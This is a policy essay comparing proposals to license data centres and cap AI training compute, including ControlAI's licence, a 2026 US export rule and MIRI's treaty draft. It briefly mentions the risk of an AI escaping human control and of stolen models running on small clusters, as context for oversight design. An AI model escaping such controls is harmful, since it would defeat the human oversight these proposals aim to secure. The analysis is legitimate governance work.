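Licensing computing providers would let construction continue but control who uses the chips. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a licence for cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. To get one, a company would have to track its hardware and verify its customers' identities. A new federal commission with members from both parties would judge applications, and it might charge fees to the companies it regulates.

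The threshold of 10¹⁷ operations per second is about the capacity of 100 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, those chips would take about eight years to perform the 10²⁵ operations at which ControlAI would require a separate licence for training. A single Blackwell rack exceeds the threshold. Many universities and hospitals would therefore need a licence even though they could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time.

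Know-your-customer rules, which require a business to check its customers' identities, come from banking. Avin's flow chart for licensing AI begins with an identity check, in which the computing provider blocks any developer on a sanctions list before training starts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers refuse large amounts of computation to unverified customers, and that regulators inspect the providers' records.

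Providers can do some of this without reading anyone's data. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose that providers count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the count reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. Reaching 10²⁶ operations on H100s takes about 69 million chip-hours at 40 per cent of full speed. If the warning came at a quarter of that, or 17 million, a customer could avoid it by dividing the work equally among five providers and using 14 million at each. The regulator would have to combine the providers' counts, and would still miss developers who own their chips.

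The Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2024 but had not finished the rule by March 2025 (the proposal is summarised in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). In November 2026 it went further with an export rule. Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo more than 12 million units of processing performance. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together. The department expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's customer checks. If the data centre refuses to provide them, the department presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases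 New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

An H100 scores 15,824 on this scale, so the limit is about 760 H100s, which draw roughly 1 megawatt and would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The rule is therefore strict about size, but whether a customer needs a licence depends on nationality. An American company could use the same chips for a far more dangerous model without this licence.

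The rule may also be vulnerable in court. The department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and it had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this to mean that officials thought they needed a new law. The House has passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, but the Senate was still considering it when Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* appeared.

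### Security as a condition of operating

Security standards suit a facility licence better than most other safety rules, because guards, locks and network connections are features of a site. They would also address a gap in model approval, since someone who steals a model can use it even if a regulator has refused its release. ControlAI's commission would set standards for cybersecurity, physical security and threats from employees. Under MIRI's draft, an international body would coordinate security standards at monitored sites.

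ControlAI's plan and MIRI's summary do not specify a pass mark, but a regulator could set one. In 2024, researchers at RAND, a policy institute, proposed five security levels for AI developers, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. A licence could require a higher level for sites with more dangerous models, and an outside team could test the site's security by trying to steal a dummy file. Limiting outgoing traffic from the computers that store a model would give staff more time to notice a theft. Copying a one-terabyte model would take 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but 22 hours at 100 megabits a second.

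Such a condition would do nothing about a dangerous model that its developer released deliberately. But it would be useful even if nobody agreed on the probability of catastrophe, because officials can check whether a site meets it.

### MIRI's agreement to cap training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is MIRI's draft of a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. People could keep using models trained before the treaty, but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

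To train a model in the middle band, a developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only approved methods, and both would have to agree in writing before training began. An international technical body could then examine partly trained versions of the model and pause training if they showed worrying abilities.

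The treaty would also give each country 120 days to move every connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. A facility would have to close unless it could show that its chips were not doing prohibited work. The technical body would run these checks, and an executive council, made up at first of only the United States and China, could veto its decisions.

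The limits are low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. The drafters, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, chose a level slightly below the 4 × 10²⁴ operations used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take a week to reach the monitored level and two years to reach the prohibited one. The 100-megawatt H100 site would reach the prohibited level in about ten hours. At that scale, limiting the size of buildings would not help, and the treaty would depend on inspectors knowing what the chips did each day.

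| Proposal | Size that triggers it | About how many H100s | What an applicant must show | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium bill | 20 MW, or any site used for AI "at scale" | 14,000 | Nothing; new laws must pass first | Congress |
| ControlAI's licence | 10¹⁷ operations a second | 100 | It tracks hardware and checks customers | A new commission |
| November 2026 export rule | 12 million units for a customer from a restricted country | 760 | Reasons for a licence despite the customer's nationality | Commerce Department |
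| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | More than 16 H100s | 16 | Its chips do no prohibited training | The technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto |

The drafters concede that the treaty would give up useful AI, end the United States' lead and create some powers that governments could abuse. They also accept that it does not yet have political support. A country that doubts the extinction risk would find these drawbacks hard to justify, but the treaty is the only one of the four proposals meant to control what every large group of chips is doing.

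### Better algorithms and scattered sites

Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a 20-megawatt H100 site that needs 200 days to train a model in 2026 would need about 67 days to train an equally capable one in 2027 and 22 days in 2028. A 20-megawatt threshold would have to drop to about 0.7 megawatts by 2029 to keep covering every site that could train such a model in 200 days, and it would then cover ordinary company and university computer rooms.

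Scher and colleagues reply that governments would have to restrict research into better training methods too. Otherwise home computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous, and they think monitoring them would be wrong even if it worked. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Such oversight would get harder as AI models do more of the research.

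A less drastic reply is that the first developer to reach a new ability usually needs the most computation. Licensing the largest sites would alert officials to that first model and give them time to prepare defences before others could match it with less computation. It would not stop those later models, so this reply suits the risk of hacking better than the risk of an AI escaping human control, where the first model might be enough to cause a disaster.

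A developer could also divide training among several data centres, as Google did with its first Gemini Ultra model in 2023. Five 19-megawatt H100 sites could reach 10²⁶ operations in 43 days with perfect connections, or in 86 days if slow connections halved their efficiency. The moratorium bill groups commonly owned sites that are "otherwise connected", though a court would have to decide whether a long fibre-optic cable meets that description. The export rule is clearer because it adds up sites that share resources or workloads.

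Small clusters are harder to regulate. MIRI's draft would ban linking unmonitored chips together and restrict research on distributed training, but MIRI says its 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable". 1,500 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 19 days, or in about 190 days if poor connections cut their efficiency by 90%. A hundred offices with 15 chips each would have that many, although buying them unnoticed would be difficult.

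### Running models and building abroad

Limits on training do little about models that already exist. If one copy of a model needs eight H100s, it draws about 11 kilowatts, less than a large electric car charger supplies, so a stolen model could run in an office. A 100-megawatt site could run almost 9,000 copies at once. Training thresholds also don't count the computation a model uses when it runs.

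Cloud companies could watch for unusual patterns, such as a customer using a huge amount of computation to look for software flaws. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that this might not stand out from ordinary heavy use. Monitoring what people ask a model would be more informative than recording who trained one, but much more intrusive. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews research on such controls and concludes that checks by providers are necessary but insufficient, partly because people can run downloadable models on their own computers. Scher and colleagues reply that governments should stop training before a dangerous model exists, since controlling its use afterwards would require harsher measures. Stopping training is sensible for future models but offers little protection against hacking tools already in circulation.

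Developers can also go abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips they accessed remotely in Southeast Asia. The November rule targets this practice. The moratorium bill would instead ban exports of AI hardware to any country without laws comparable to those it demands of Congress. Since Congress has not passed those laws, almost no country could qualify at first. The ban would make it harder to move American projects overseas, but it would not apply to a data centre equipped with Chinese-made chips.

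The American government can also regulate data centres that American companies operate in other countries. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Yi, Nie and colleagues (2025) reviewed 775 projects outside the United States and found that the government can control chips after export when the operators are American. It can do so only while customers need American operators.

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. MIRI therefore argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud services could deter countries that refused to join. Its proposed treaty would permit sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on sites developing superintelligence. Threatening to bomb a data centre might deter a government, but it could also start the kind of war the treaty is meant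 to avoid.

### Hospitals and science

The moratorium bill has no exemption for medicine or research, whereas New York's order exempts sites used mainly for either. Under the bill, a national laboratory could not build or upgrade a supercomputer for climate science that drew more than 20 megawatts and used liquid cooling, as the largest ones do. A hospital could keep using its existing computers but might pay more for cloud services if demand kept growing while supply stayed fixed.

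Suppose customers used 90 per cent of the 100-megawatt site for medicine, science and ordinary business, and 10 per cent for frontier training. About $300 million of the $330 million cost of a year's delay would come from holding up work unrelated to the dangerous use. A licence could instead let the site open and require approval for any training run above a set size. The operator would need to keep records of chip use that prove it followed the rule, but this would cost less than leaving the building empty.

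MIRI's draft allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work that the head of the technical body judges safe, subject to the executive council's veto. This is better than exempting whole sites, because a developer could rent space in an exempt hospital's data centre and train anything there. However, hospitals would sometimes wait for international inspectors.

### Fixed permits and renewable conditions

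A building permit is a poor place to set a limit on training runs. If officials approved a site in 2026 with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, and algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a run at that limit in 2030 could produce a model that would have taken about 8 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026. The building and its permit could easily last beyond 2030.

Officials may not be able to change a permit after issuing it, because developers who have spent money in reliance on it often claim a vested right to build on its original terms. Mondaq reports that a company in Chatham County, North Carolina, is making this claim in a lawsuit over a moratorium. The company reportedly spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt site after the county confirmed that its zoning allowed the use.

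A separate operating licence avoids much of this difficulty if it expires and the law allows its conditions to change. Large American polluters have federal operating permits that they must renew every five years. The November export rule has some of this flexibility, since a data centre abroad can need authorisation for chips it already owns if it starts renting them to a restricted customer. MIRI's technical body could change the limits on computation immediately in an emergency, but the change would last only 30 days unless the executive council agreed to it.

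Hardware could enforce a licence's expiry date. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that need a cryptographic licence, a code from an authority, before they will perform a very large training run. The authority could stop such runs by refusing to renew the code. If the chips needed a code for all work, the authority could switch off the whole site, including any computing it provided to a hospital.

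Investors dislike conditions that can change, with reason, since the government shut off two Anthropic models without warning in June. If they demanded one extra percentage point of return on the $3.3 billion site, it would cost $33 million a year. A legislature could limit this cost by fixing the rules on noise, land and building design at the construction permit stage, and making only the security standards and the limits on large training runs renewable. It could also require notice before each change, except in an emergency. Most of the site's customers would never train a model large enough to fall under the renewable limits.
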